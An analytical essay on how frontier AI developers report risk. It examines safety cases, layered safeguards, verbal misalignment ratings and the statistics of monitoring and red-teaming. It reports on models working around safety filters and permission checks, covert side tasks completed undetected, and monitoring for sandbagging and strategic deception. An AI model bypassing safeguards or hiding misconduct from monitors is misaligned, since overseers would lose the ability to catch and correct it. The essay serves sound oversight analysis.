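OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices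 and incident investigation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection at each stage. During research, the company isolates models from the internet. Before its staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment, and it then monitors the model closely. After public release, it adds protections against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, highlights that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

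That number describes how quickly a safeguard works once a person or program has noticed a problem. To estimate the risk, a reader also needs to know what share of problems the monitors notice, how much damage a model can do in 35 seconds, and how often all the safeguards will fail together. The layers are useful even without those figures, and isolating a model from the internet probably reduces the risk more than any statistical test could.

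OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and resolving disputes. An outside assessor with this much access could measure things that a reader of the published documents can't, such as whether two monitors miss the same cases.

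### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic expresses its conclusions as verbal ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk as very low for Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. By September, the rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes that change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

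Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards for approved users. The misalignment rating stayed at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating, but writes that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line, and he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

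A claim that a rate is "acceptably small" is hard to check unless it includes a number. The United Nations' climate panel, for example, uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. That would be alarming for a catastrophe, even though it is ordinary in a weather forecast.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* explains its reasoning in more detail than most developers provide. It divides misalignment into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk depends on whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. The report argues for eight claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

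Many of these claims depend on the first one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. If they lack these capabilities, the absence of observed misconduct is good evidence that there is little to find. But a model that has them could be misaligned, hide it and get past the safeguards, which would make several of the reassuring estimates unreliable at once.

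Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of the three factors has a probability of 1% when the first claim is true, which makes the product one in a million. If the claim is false, each rises to 30% and the product is 2.7%. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the overall risk is

$$0.95\times10^{-6}+0.05\times0.027\approx0.00135$$

or about 1 in 740. Nearly all of it comes from the 5%. Evidence about covert abilities is therefore worth much more here than another million clean transcripts. On this point the system card is candid. It describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic considers "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

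*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary by a cybersecurity specialist, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a misuse classifier that it had overlooked for eleven months, then raised its assessment of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the episode is an example of the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula, because the earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

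METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review that drew on some nonpublic material, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Even so, the risk might have been very low.

### Which numbers come with the claims

The executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card contains one rate. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in all of these cases.

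The more important result is that the monitoring found no sandbagging, no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. To turn this count of zero into an upper limit, a reader needs the number of completions monitored and the monitors' recall, and the summary gives neither. If Anthropic monitored ten million completions and would have caught 60% of such behavior, the 95% limit is 0.5 per million. If the monitors would have caught only 1% of well-hidden deception, the limit for that behavior is 30 per million. Readers can look for evidence about recall in the August *Risk Report*, which has a section on how well the automated monitors perform.

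The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports its counts more openly. In public red-teaming, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Because these were deliberate attacks, the rate is much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

| | Gray Swan's front page | Anthropic's executive summary for Mythos 5.1 |
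|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.8% of attempts | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions |
| Sample size | 5.7 million attempts | Not given |
| Confidence limits | Not given | Not given |
| Judge's error rates | Not given | Not given |
| Number of searches | 17 benchmarks and 19 challenges | Areas tested, but no total number of tests |

Gray Swan also states that it publishes every result from its benchmarks, which lets readers correct for the number of searches. It reports that the 157,308 successful attacks came from only 1,179 attackers, an average of 133 each. Readers need both numbers to estimate the range of error in the 2.8% rate. If all the successes were independent, the relative error would be about 0.25%. If each attacker kept reusing one trick, there would be only 1,179 independent successes, and the relative error would be at least 3%.
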